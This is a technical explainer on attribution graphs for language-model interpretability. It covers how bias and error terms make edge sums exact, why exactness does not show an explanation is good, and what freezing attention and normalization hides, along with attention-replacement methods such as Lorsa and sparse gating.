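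A graph with one embedding, one error node and two features is enough to check this. Let the virtual weights be 2 from feature A to feature B, 0.5 from A to the output, and 1 from B to the output. The incoming edges are:

| Target | From embedding | From error node | From A | From B | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 0 | – | – | −1 | 3 |
| Feature B | 1 | −2 | 6 | – | 0 | 5 |
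| Output | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

The embedding has three paths to the output. The path through A and then B contributes $4 \times 2 \times 1 = 8$, the path through A alone contributes $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, and the path through B alone contributes 1, for a total of 11. The error node contributes −2 through B and 0.5 directly, for a total of −1.5. Feature A's bias contributes $-1 \times (2 \times 1 + 0.5) = -2.5$ and the output's bias contributes 1, so the biases together contribute −1.5. The sum of all contributions is $11 - 1.5 - 1.5 = 8$, which equals the output's value.

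The words of the prompt therefore contribute 11 to a logit of 8. This total is correct, but someone who reports only the paths from the embeddings has not decomposed the output. These path sums also keep their signs, whereas the influence scores that software uses for pruning ignore signs and so do not add up to the logit.

Dunefsky and colleagues had already derived a chained sum of this kind. Their sum holds only if the graph includes every path and every bias and the transcoders make no errors. Their search algorithm keeps only the highest-scoring paths at each step, so the graphs it produces don't add up to the total. They suggested adding error nodes to account for the missing paths and the transcoder errors.

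### Where the biases go

Biases can enter the sum at several places:

| Bias | How it reaches a target feature |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Adds directly to the feature's pre-activation |
| Decoder | Adds to the predicted MLP output, then travels through the frozen layers like an embedding |
| Attention output | Adds to the stream after an attention layer, then travels in the same way |
| Normalization | Some kinds, such as LayerNorm, add a learned constant after the division |

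The original MLP layers' biases need no separate entry because they are already part of the MLP output that the features and errors together reproduce.

Published graphs differ in how they handle the constant term $b_t$. Ameisen and colleagues write their encoder and decoder without biases, and none of their four node types represents a bias. Their sum is exact as written if the attention and normalization layers also have no biases. Otherwise it is off by $b_t$, unless another node absorbs the constants.

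Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in the paper that introduced the open *circuit-tracer* library, include an encoder bias and a decoder bias in their transcoder formulas. The decoder bias doesn't belong to any one feature. It is also absent from the error node, which holds only what the transcoder's reconstruction misses, because the reconstruction already includes it. The library's documentation lists the sources of edges as active features, error nodes and input tokens. On these definitions, the sum of the edges into a node should differ from the node's pre-activation by a constant. The documentation doesn't specify whether the code adds the decoder bias to the error node, which would close part of the gap.

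*DifFRACT* is more explicit, combining the encoder and decoder biases, the shifts from normalization and the constant part of the frozen attention pathway into one number per target and excluding that number from the decomposition. In their general formula, Dunefsky and colleagues treat bias vectors as starting points of paths, but they set the encoder bias aside when deriving the edge between two features. When Kamath and colleagues break an attention score down into features, they keep a bias term and an error term, and all the terms together add up to the score.

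Leaving out a bias doesn't change any edge weight, since a constant has no effect on a derivative, but it can still mislead a reader. In the example, the only edge into feature A is 4 but its activation is 3, and a reader couldn't explain the difference from a graph without bias nodes.

### How the older methods dealt with biases

The same constants cause trouble for gradient times input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, gave the classic treatment. They proved that in a ReLU network without biases, the scores from gradient times input sum exactly to the output. In a network with biases, the sum becomes exact again if each bias also gets a score, equal to its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it:

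$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

Giving the constant its own score fixes the earlier example of $y = \max(0,\, 2x - 3)$ at $x = 2$, where gradient times input gave a score of 4 for an output of 1. The derivative with respect to the constant is 1, so the constant scores −3, and the two scores add up to the output, $4 - 3 = 1$.

They also proved that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no method that scores only the inputs can have both of these properties: the output can be recovered from the scores, and the scores depend only on the weights and biases of the linear piece that contains the input. The reason is that a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a bias, and $D$ scores cannot represent $D + 1$ numbers.

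Their example uses integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. The function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$ but 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, so a different input looks more important at each point. Yet at both points the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. The scores sum to the output each time, but they include slopes from the region where both inputs are at most 1, which contains neither point.

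Giving biases their own scores has a drawback, because users can't see a bias in an image or a sentence. *Bias Also Matters* instead passes each layer's bias back to that layer's inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret's method is built on the exact sum, but its image version discards the bias terms of the fully connected layers, as the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out.

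The same choice arises in LRP. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit and its bias contributes −2, so its activation is 2, and this 2 is to be distributed to the inputs. If a rule divides each contribution by the activation to get each input's fraction, the inputs receive 3 and 1, twice the amount available. If it divides by the sum of the two contributions instead, they receive 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2 but include the bias's effect in the inputs' shares. Attribution graphs with bias terms avoid this choice by counting the bias as a source, as Srinivas and Fleuret do.

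### Why an exact sum is no evidence of a good explanation

Srinivas and Fleuret extended their formula to networks with other nonlinear functions. Where the slope doesn't account for all of a function's output, they call the remainder an "implicit bias" and add it to the list. This term resembles the later error node. They acknowledge that adding it makes the total right by definition.

The argument for attribution graphs has three premises:

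1. The error nodes make every MLP output exact by definition.
2. The frozen layers are linear, so they preserve sums.
3. Every vector in the stream comes from an embedding, a feature, an error or a bias, and the full sum includes all four.

The sum, like the local replacement model's output, is exact even with a poor transcoder, because none of the premises requires the transcoder to predict the MLP well or to have interpretable features.

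Suppose the MLP layers together add 5 to a logit. A good transcoder might split this into 4.5 from features and 0.5 from errors. A transcoder with random decoder vectors might give −20 from features and 25 from errors, and one whose features never activate would give 0 from features and 5 from errors. All three pass the test because each pair sums to 5. The test can catch a mistake in the software, but an exact sum is not evidence of a good explanation, since good and bad transcoders both produce one every time.

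The undated blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* describes a toy cross-layer transcoder with eight layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. Every pre-activation matched the sum of its incoming edges to within about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. The toy did not stand in for a real language model.

The sums give each edge a clear meaning, even if they don't measure the quality of the graph. If an edge of weight 6 enters a feature with a pre-activation of 12, it supplies half of that pre-activation, and the remaining edges and biases supply the other 6. By contrast, a gradient-times-input score of 4 for an output of 1 is not a part of the output in any useful sense. The edge weight follows from the source's activation and the frozen weights, and is not chosen to make the total come out right. Only the error nodes are defined as remainders. Hanna and colleagues similarly contrast these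 exact edge weights with earlier gradient-based methods, which only estimated the effect of one feature on another.

The shares depend on the choice of transcoder. A different transcoder for the same MLP layers would yield different features and edges, but the totals would be just as exact. The edges are shares only in a loose sense, since an edge can be negative or larger than the total. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

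### Three meanings of "completeness"

The sums satisfy completeness as the attribution literature uses the word. Research on circuits uses the same word for two other things.

| Meaning | What it describes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The axiom | A set of attributions | They sum to the quantity explained |
| The circuit criterion | A subset of a model's components | The subset and the full model behave alike when the same parts are removed from both |
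| The completeness score | An attribution graph | No fixed requirement; the score is higher when less of the nodes' input comes from error nodes |

The circuit criterion comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small works out which person a sentence refers to. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ a measure of task performance. The circuit is complete if $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of its components. The criterion is meant to catch backup routes that the circuit leaves out.

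An attribution can be complete in one of these senses but not in another, even on a very small network. Suppose two routes carry the values 5 and 4, and the output is the larger one. A network can compute this with one ReLU feature, $\max(0,\, r_1 - r_2)$, whose activation it adds to $r_2$. The path sums are 5 for the first route and $4 - 4 = 0$ for the second. They add up to the output, so they satisfy the axiom, and there are no errors to lower the completeness score. A circuit containing only the first route, which a researcher might propose from these totals, fails Wang and colleagues' criterion. When that route is removed, the full network still outputs 4, but the circuit outputs 0.

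The completeness score can be below 1 even when the axiom holds. Ameisen and colleagues show two graphs for a patent-office text that ends in "telephone". The score is 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, although error nodes make the sums exact in both graphs.

### An impossibility theorem

Even for methods that satisfy the axiom without any error nodes, exact sums may reveal little about what a model would do if its input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a strong version of this. By "features" they mean a model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income, and their theorem covers methods with two properties:

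- **Complete:** the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score is the one it would get if its function were the whole model.

"Linear" here describes how a method treats sums of functions, so the model itself may be highly nonlinear. Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, as does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

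The theorem concerns a user who wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model near a particular input, for example that raising income raises the output or that it lowers it. The user sees only the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. For any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores,

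$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which already meets this limit.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the input can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline puts some weight on the part of that interval outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes ones that combine any behavior inside the neighborhood with suitable linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

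A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second equals $2 - x$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and below 0.8 it follows a straight line down to 0 at $x = 0$. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both. Yet raising the input slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. With more inputs, linearity allows the same construction for any one of them.

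Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values (the scores SHAP computes) to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the methods do this badly on typical models, so they also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong at least a quarter of the time under their choice of baseline. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling which direction to change an input and finding inputs that didn't matter locally. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, could do better on tabular data, but every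 method was close to guessing on images.

The theorem has exceptions. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about ranking inputs that are strongly correlated with each other.

### Does the theorem apply to edges between features?

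Bilodeau and colleagues did not study attribution graphs, so any application of their theorem to them is an inference. The theorem does not apply to a direct edge in the local replacement model. The target's pre-activation is a linear function of its sources plus a constant, and the virtual weight is the true slope. The edge weights satisfy both properties, with all sources set to zero as the baseline, but the class of possible models contains only functions of this form, so it fails the theorem's richness assumption.

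Path sums pass through features that have thresholds, so they are not linear for changes of every size. As long as no feature crosses its threshold, they correctly predict the effect of a change in the local replacement model. They are slopes multiplied by values at the current input, so they are closer to the gradient than to SHAP or integrated gradients.

The theorem doesn't formally cover the original model either. That model is rich enough, but the edge weights no longer meet the theorem's definition of completeness for it. Their sum includes errors and biases computed for one prompt, and it doesn't equal the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at a baseline.

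Its central idea still applies to attribution graphs. Suppose a source has activation 3, and the target's pre-activation is the source's activation times 4 times an attention weight. The attention weight is 0.5 on this prompt, so the edge weight is 6. In one model, the attention weight stays at 0.5 whatever the source does. In another, it drops to 0.3 when the source's activation rises to 4. That rise increases the target to 8 in the first model and lowers it to 4.8 in the second. Both models have the same edge weight on this prompt, so no one could tell from it alone which effect to expect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running a model repeatedly on changed inputs when the answer matters. The equivalent for an attribution graph is to change a feature in the original model and measure what happens.

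## What is lost by freezing attention and normalization

The edges into a target add up partly because freezing attention patterns and normalization denominators sets every effect that works by changing them to zero. A feature can therefore be essential to an output even though no path in the graph leads from it to that output.

### A feature with no score and a large effect

Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens whose values are 10 and 0. Their attention scores are 2.2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the head's output is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$.

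One feature at the first token supplies the whole score of 2.2 through the key vector (the vector that the head compares with the query) and contributes nothing to the value of 10. If we remove this feature, both scores are 0, both weights become 0.5, and the output falls to 5. The feature's frozen attribution is 0 because it has no effect on the output while the weights stay fixed.

| Source | Frozen score | Gradient times input through the softmax, query fixed | Fall in output when removed |
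|---|---|---|---|
| First token's value | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Second token's value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key feature | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 13 |

Freezing the attention weights gives no credit to what made the head attend where it did, because all of it goes to what the head moved. Unfreezing them doesn't solve the problem. Gradient times input then gives the key feature about half of its true effect, and the scores no longer add up to 9. The output depends on both the value and the attention, so removing either one loses some of the same 9. The true effects therefore add up to 13, and no set of scores that sums to 9 could match all of them.

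The product rule of calculus shows exactly what freezing leaves out. For a head with output $y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $\alpha_j$ are the attention weights and $v_j$ the values, the derivative with respect to a feature's activation $a$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = \sum_j \alpha_j \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial a} + \sum_j v_j \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial a}$$

Freezing keeps the first sum and sets the second to zero. Many features contribute to both, so their edges capture only part of their effect. Suppose a single feature supplies both the value of 10 and the score of 2.2, and the second token's value is 4, so that the output is 9.4. The frozen model predicts that removing the feature lowers the output to 0.4. The true result is 2, because the second token's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

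### Three prompts on which the graphs fell short

Ameisen and colleagues published several failures of this kind. One involves induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it answered "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for the token "Sally" to the output and to features that promote saying "Sally". It shows that the model answered "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why the model copied that word instead of another.

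In a two-layer attention-only model, older methods could supply the missing step by showing that the head attends to "Sally" because "Sally" follows "Aunt", which matches the current word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be seen here as "a kind of regression".

Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model correctly chose B. The graph traces this answer mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers later found three features that were active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and confirmed through interventions that these features were crucial. The model apparently used them to determine where to attend, so they mainly affected the attention patterns, which the graph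 treats as constant.

The third prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each start a path to the output, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesize that "National" matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns. It may also matter less because the prompt already contains its initial. The graph can't distinguish these explanations, because a word with no effect and a word that only affects attention patterns both score close to zero.

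### The case for freezing attention anyway

Ameisen and colleagues defend the split as deliberate. Researchers first explain what the model does given its attention patterns, then separately ask why it has those patterns. The first step has an exact linear answer, and for some behaviors it may be all a reader needs. In the Dallas example, the steps from city to state and from state to capital are more interesting than the fact that some head attends to "Dallas", the only city in the prompt.

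The defense is valid but limited. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies of behaviors in which attention was not central, so their success is weak evidence that the method would work on a random prompt. They also report "many cases" in which leaving out attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and suspect that similar circuits are at work across a wide variety of prompts.

Adding the attention weights to the graph would not be enough, because they show where a head attended but not why. Attention weights are also disputed as a guide to what matters in the input. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that in 2019 Jain and Wallace found only a low correlation between attention weights and the importance of input features. Researchers have since tried to explain why heads attend where they do.

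### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. Their starting point is that the score, before the softmax, is bilinear: it is linear in the residual stream at the query position if the key position is fixed, and the other way around. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions, the score is

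$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where the matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. They write each stream as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, a bias and a reconstruction error, and multiply out. A query feature with activation $a_i$ and vector $v_i$, paired with a key feature with activation $a'_j$ and vector $v'_j$, contributes $a_i\, a'_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v'_j$. The biases and errors form pairs in the same way, and all the terms together add up to the score.

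For example, suppose the query side has a "multiple choice" feature with activation 2 and a bias, and the key side has a "correct answer" feature with activation 3 and an error. If the two features interact with a weight of 0.4, their pair contributes $2 \times 3 \times 0.4 = 2.4$. The full set of terms might be:

| | Key: "correct answer" | Key: error |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "multiple choice" | 2.4 | 0 |
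| Query: bias | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The score is 2.9. Removing the "correct answer" feature lowers it by 3, and removing the "multiple choice" feature lowers it by 2.4. Removing either feature also removes the pair's contribution of 2.4, so that amount is counted in both effects. The effects of single features therefore don't add up to the score, although the contributions of pairs do.

The sum alone does not determine the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. A score of 2.9 gives a weight of 0.9 if the only other position has a score of 0.7, but a weight of 0.5 if that position also has a score of 2.9. To learn why a head attended to one position, a researcher may need to know why it did not attend to another. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms at every position, including the negative ones, but must still find the important inhibitory effects by hand. The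 number of terms is also a difficulty, because one head has 10,000 pairs of features for every pair of positions if a hundred features are active on each side.

#### Connecting heads to edges

To use these explanations in a graph, researchers must also know which heads carried each edge. Between transcoder features many layers apart, there are too many paths through the heads to separate. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then has an attention part, an MLP part and a residual part. The attention part is a sum over heads $h$:

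$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their vectors, $O_h V_h$ is the head's output-value map, and $\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$ is the head's attention weight between the two features' positions. Each term, called a head loading, is one head's share of the edge.

This design still freezes the attention weights when it computes edges, and it explains the attention scores in a separate step. It also still linearizes the normalization before the query and key. The main drawback is that edges are no longer linear through the MLPs, which sparse autoencoders do not replace. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that insert features into the attention layers, including one that kept the cross-layer transcoders. In these designs, errors built up across layers until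 error nodes dominated the attributions, which the researchers judged a worse problem than the loss of linearity.

#### What the method found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the text attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. In an earlier step, heads that matched "first name" features on the query side with "title preceding name" features on the key side had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in the query-key calculation of the relevant heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

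They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads compensate by attending to it. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. So even a correct explanation of a single head's scores can be a poor guide to what happens when that head changes.

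On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features at the correct option. The query side's bias made them generally tend to attend to correct answers, and signs of a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. The researchers could not fully explain how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

An attribution graph that adds up all the attention heads can hide the step that determines the answer. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it answers "No". In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong input from features on the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs did not explain the different answers. However, different heads carried the input. One set attended to "banana" when the color fitted, and another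 when it did not. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$.

These are a few chosen prompts, and Kamath and colleagues do not expect the heads to play only these roles. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for studying attention heads, modeled on tools that show what activates a feature across a whole dataset.

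### Replacing the attention layers

Several groups have tried to do for attention layers what transcoders do for MLPs. One reason is attention superposition, the hypothesis that one operation can be spread over several heads while each head contributes to several operations. If so, any one head's scores could be misleading.

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports preliminary results from early attempts at Anthropic to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate a real one. Some heads in the trained layer were interpretable, but the researchers could not overcome the training difficulties.

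They had more success with multitoken transcoders, whose features move information between positions using weighted combinations of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, which supports the superposition hypothesis. The features are linear once the attention patterns are fixed, but they take those patterns from the original model, so they show what information moves and from where, but not why the heads attend there.

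Jermyn and colleagues therefore also tried to model the attention patterns, using query and key features that each interact with only one partner, which would have avoided the large number of pairs. In its simplest form, the method had trouble reproducing the original patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance.

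#### Low-rank sparse attention

A more complete replacement came from the OpenMOSS group. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a layer called Lorsa to predict the output of an attention layer from its input. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads of a layer with about 6,000, of which only 64 are active at each token. It has eight times as many parameters as the original layer. Each Lorsa head reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction, so a single number describes its activation at position $i$:

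$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value that the head reads at $j$. With the attention weights fixed, the activation is linear in what the head reads at earlier positions. The key feature still does not appear in the sum. For example, if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the values are 10 and 0, $z$ is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. Lorsa adds a single query-key calculation for each unit, which researchers can examine without combining the patterns of several original heads. He and colleagues found that about a quarter of Lorsa heads corresponded to operations spread over more than one original head.

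In 24 tests of how well automatic descriptions fitted Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and about equally well in the rest. Some heads had quite precise roles. On the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three heads carried the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

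OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. When Lindsey and colleagues published their joint account, no one had yet used open models to reproduce the extension of attribution graphs to attention. Anyone can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes. Attention units appear as separate nodes, and selecting one shows the features that contributed most to its attention score, individually and in query-key pairs.

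The Lorsa replacement is trained to match the attention layer's output, not its attention patterns, and He and colleagues found that its query-key calculations are not simply copies of the original ones. An explanation of why a Lorsa head attends to a token is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model.

### Making the model's own attention sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that fewer heads and positions are involved. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every connection between two positions in every head. The gate is either open or closed, and the match between the query and key vectors determines how likely it is to open. The gates multiply the usual softmax weights:

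$$\text{output} = \left[G \odot \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right] V$$

Here $G$ is the matrix of gates, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the query, key and value vectors, and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a chosen limit.

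The method closed nearly all the connections with little drop in accuracy. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of them, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 for the original model. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original.

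Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built attribution graphs. To measure how much a head or a single query-key connection contributed to an edge, they recomputed the edge with that component blocked and took the difference. On average over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key connections and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. The time to analyze a graph fell from several hours to several minutes, because a closed connection contributes exactly zero and the software can skip it.

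For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five connections carried 80% of the link from the features for "large" to the output "small". In the original model, the same share involved more than forty heads. Draye and colleagues traced the queries of the five connections mainly to features for bracketed tokens, and the keys to features for "opposite" and "large". They consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found on a similar French prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although there the "opposite" features acted on the query side.

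The edges in these graphs are linear, as in ordinary attribution graphs, including through the MLPs, because the method still uses transcoders and freezes every other nonlinearity. Sparsity makes it easier to find the heads behind an edge, but it doesn't make a frozen edge better at predicting what happens when attention changes, and could make it worse. If removing the key feature in the worked example closed the gate on the first token, the output would fall from 9 to 0 rather than to 5, because the gates act after the softmax and the lost weight does not move elsewhere. The graphs also describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original even though the two have similar losses and so predict text about equally well.

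### What a frozen denominator hides

Normalization raises a separate problem. Each denominator depends on everything in the residual stream at its position, so every source affects how strongly every other source counts. Freezing the denominator removes this effect from the graph. In the earlier example, where we divided $(3, 4)$ by its length, the second coordinate had a frozen score of 0 for the output of 0.6, but setting that coordinate to 0 would raise the output to 1.

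A model could adjust its confidence by changing the final normalization denominator. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, which give the first a probability of 98%. A feature then writes a large vector in a direction that affects neither logit directly but doubles the denominator. The logits become 2 and 0, and the probability falls to 88%. Because the feature acts only through the denominator, which is frozen in the attribution graph, its edge weight to both outputs is zero.

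Researchers have proposed that some "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 depend on normalization. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing normalization from GPT-2 models. They replaced the denominators with fixed averages, one layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each step. The neurons were inactive in the resulting models.

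Baroni and colleagues also measured how much freezing the denominator distorts attributions to the output. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they computed the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, holding the final normalization denominator constant. They then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the denominator, and measured the actual change in the logit. Over 1,000 sequences, the average difference between the two values was 49% of the average true effect. In the model without normalization, the difference was zero.

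The first of these calculations closely resembles that of an edge running directly from a source to an output node. The 49% figure may not carry over to attribution graphs, because their sources are usually features instead of whole heads and their output nodes subtract the average logit. But using smaller sources would not necessarily remove the error. In the $(3, 4)$ example, the true slope of the output with respect to the second coordinate is −0.096 even for a tiny change, while the frozen slope is 0.

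A frozen denominator is exact in the models without normalization, because they already use constants. These models predict text almost as well as the originals. Removing normalization from GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the study, raised the loss by only about 0.03. But this required retraining, because replacing all the denominators at once damaged the model irreparably. Freezing is still the usual practice for ordinary models. *DifFRACT*, published in June 2026, recomputes the mean that LayerNorm subtracts but keeps the denominator at its recorded value.

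When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the effects pointed in related directions, but their sizes diverged badly over several layers. They suspect that frozen normalization denominators are the cause. For example, if we double the first coordinate of $(3, 4)$, dividing by the frozen norm of 5 raises the first output coordinate from 0.6 to 1.2. Recomputing the norm raises it only to 0.83 and keeps it from ever exceeding 1. Without this limit, a perturbation can keep growing from layer to layer.

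Attention cannot be the cause in this test, because the researchers froze the attention patterns in both models. The frozen normalization denominators are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they are frozen whichever transcoder is used, yet the sizes were further off with larger transcoders. Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalization did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one internal activation with another. Earlier work had led researchers to expect an improvement. Most of the method's error must therefore come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

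## Feature thresholds, saturation and features that stay silent

Freezing attention and normalization leaves each feature's threshold as the only nonlinearity in the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, whose slope is 1 when the pre-activation $h$ is above the threshold $\theta$ and 0 when it is below. Edges into a feature are exact in the frozen model, but a path through the feature is exact only while the feature stays active. The graph takes the set of active features as given. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* lists the ReLUs among the parts it freezes.

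### Saturation in a graph

The standard example of saturation comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their function is $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This violates their sensitivity axiom, which requires a variable to get a nonzero score if the input and baseline differ only in that variable and have different outputs.

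A transcoder feature can compute the inner part of this function. Let its pre-activation be $1 - x$ and its threshold 0, and let the output be 1 minus its activation. At $x = 2$ the pre-activation is −1, so the feature is silent and has no node in the graph. No path leads from $x$ to the output, and the output's whole value of 1 comes from its bias. The attributions sum exactly to the output, but $x$ receives none. Srinivas and Fleuret's method divides the output the same way, assigning 1 to the outer constant and 0 to everything else.

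Another transcoder could compute the same function as $x - \max(0,\, x - 1)$. At $x = 2$ its feature is active, and the graph contains a direct edge of 2 from $x$ to the output and a path of −2 through the feature. The total for $x$ is again 0, and the feature's bias contributes the output of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. The path totals meet this requirement. The edges don't, because a graph is meant to describe how the output was computed. A reader of this graph would see that $x$ is involved and that something cancels its effect, but would see no connection between $x$ and the output in the first transcoder's graph.

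Saturation can also be gradual. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ but has a slope of only 0.034 at $x = 1$. A single JumpReLU feature can't flatten this way, since its slope is 1 whenever it is active. A transcoder has to approximate such a curve with features that switch on and off, so the saturation appears in a graph as silent features or opposing paths.

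### A small edge that switches a feature off

Suppose source A adds 1.0 to a feature's pre-activation and source B adds 0.2. The total of 1.2 exceeds the threshold of 1.1, so the activation is 1.2.

| Source removed | Its edge weight | New pre-activation | New activation | Fall in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |

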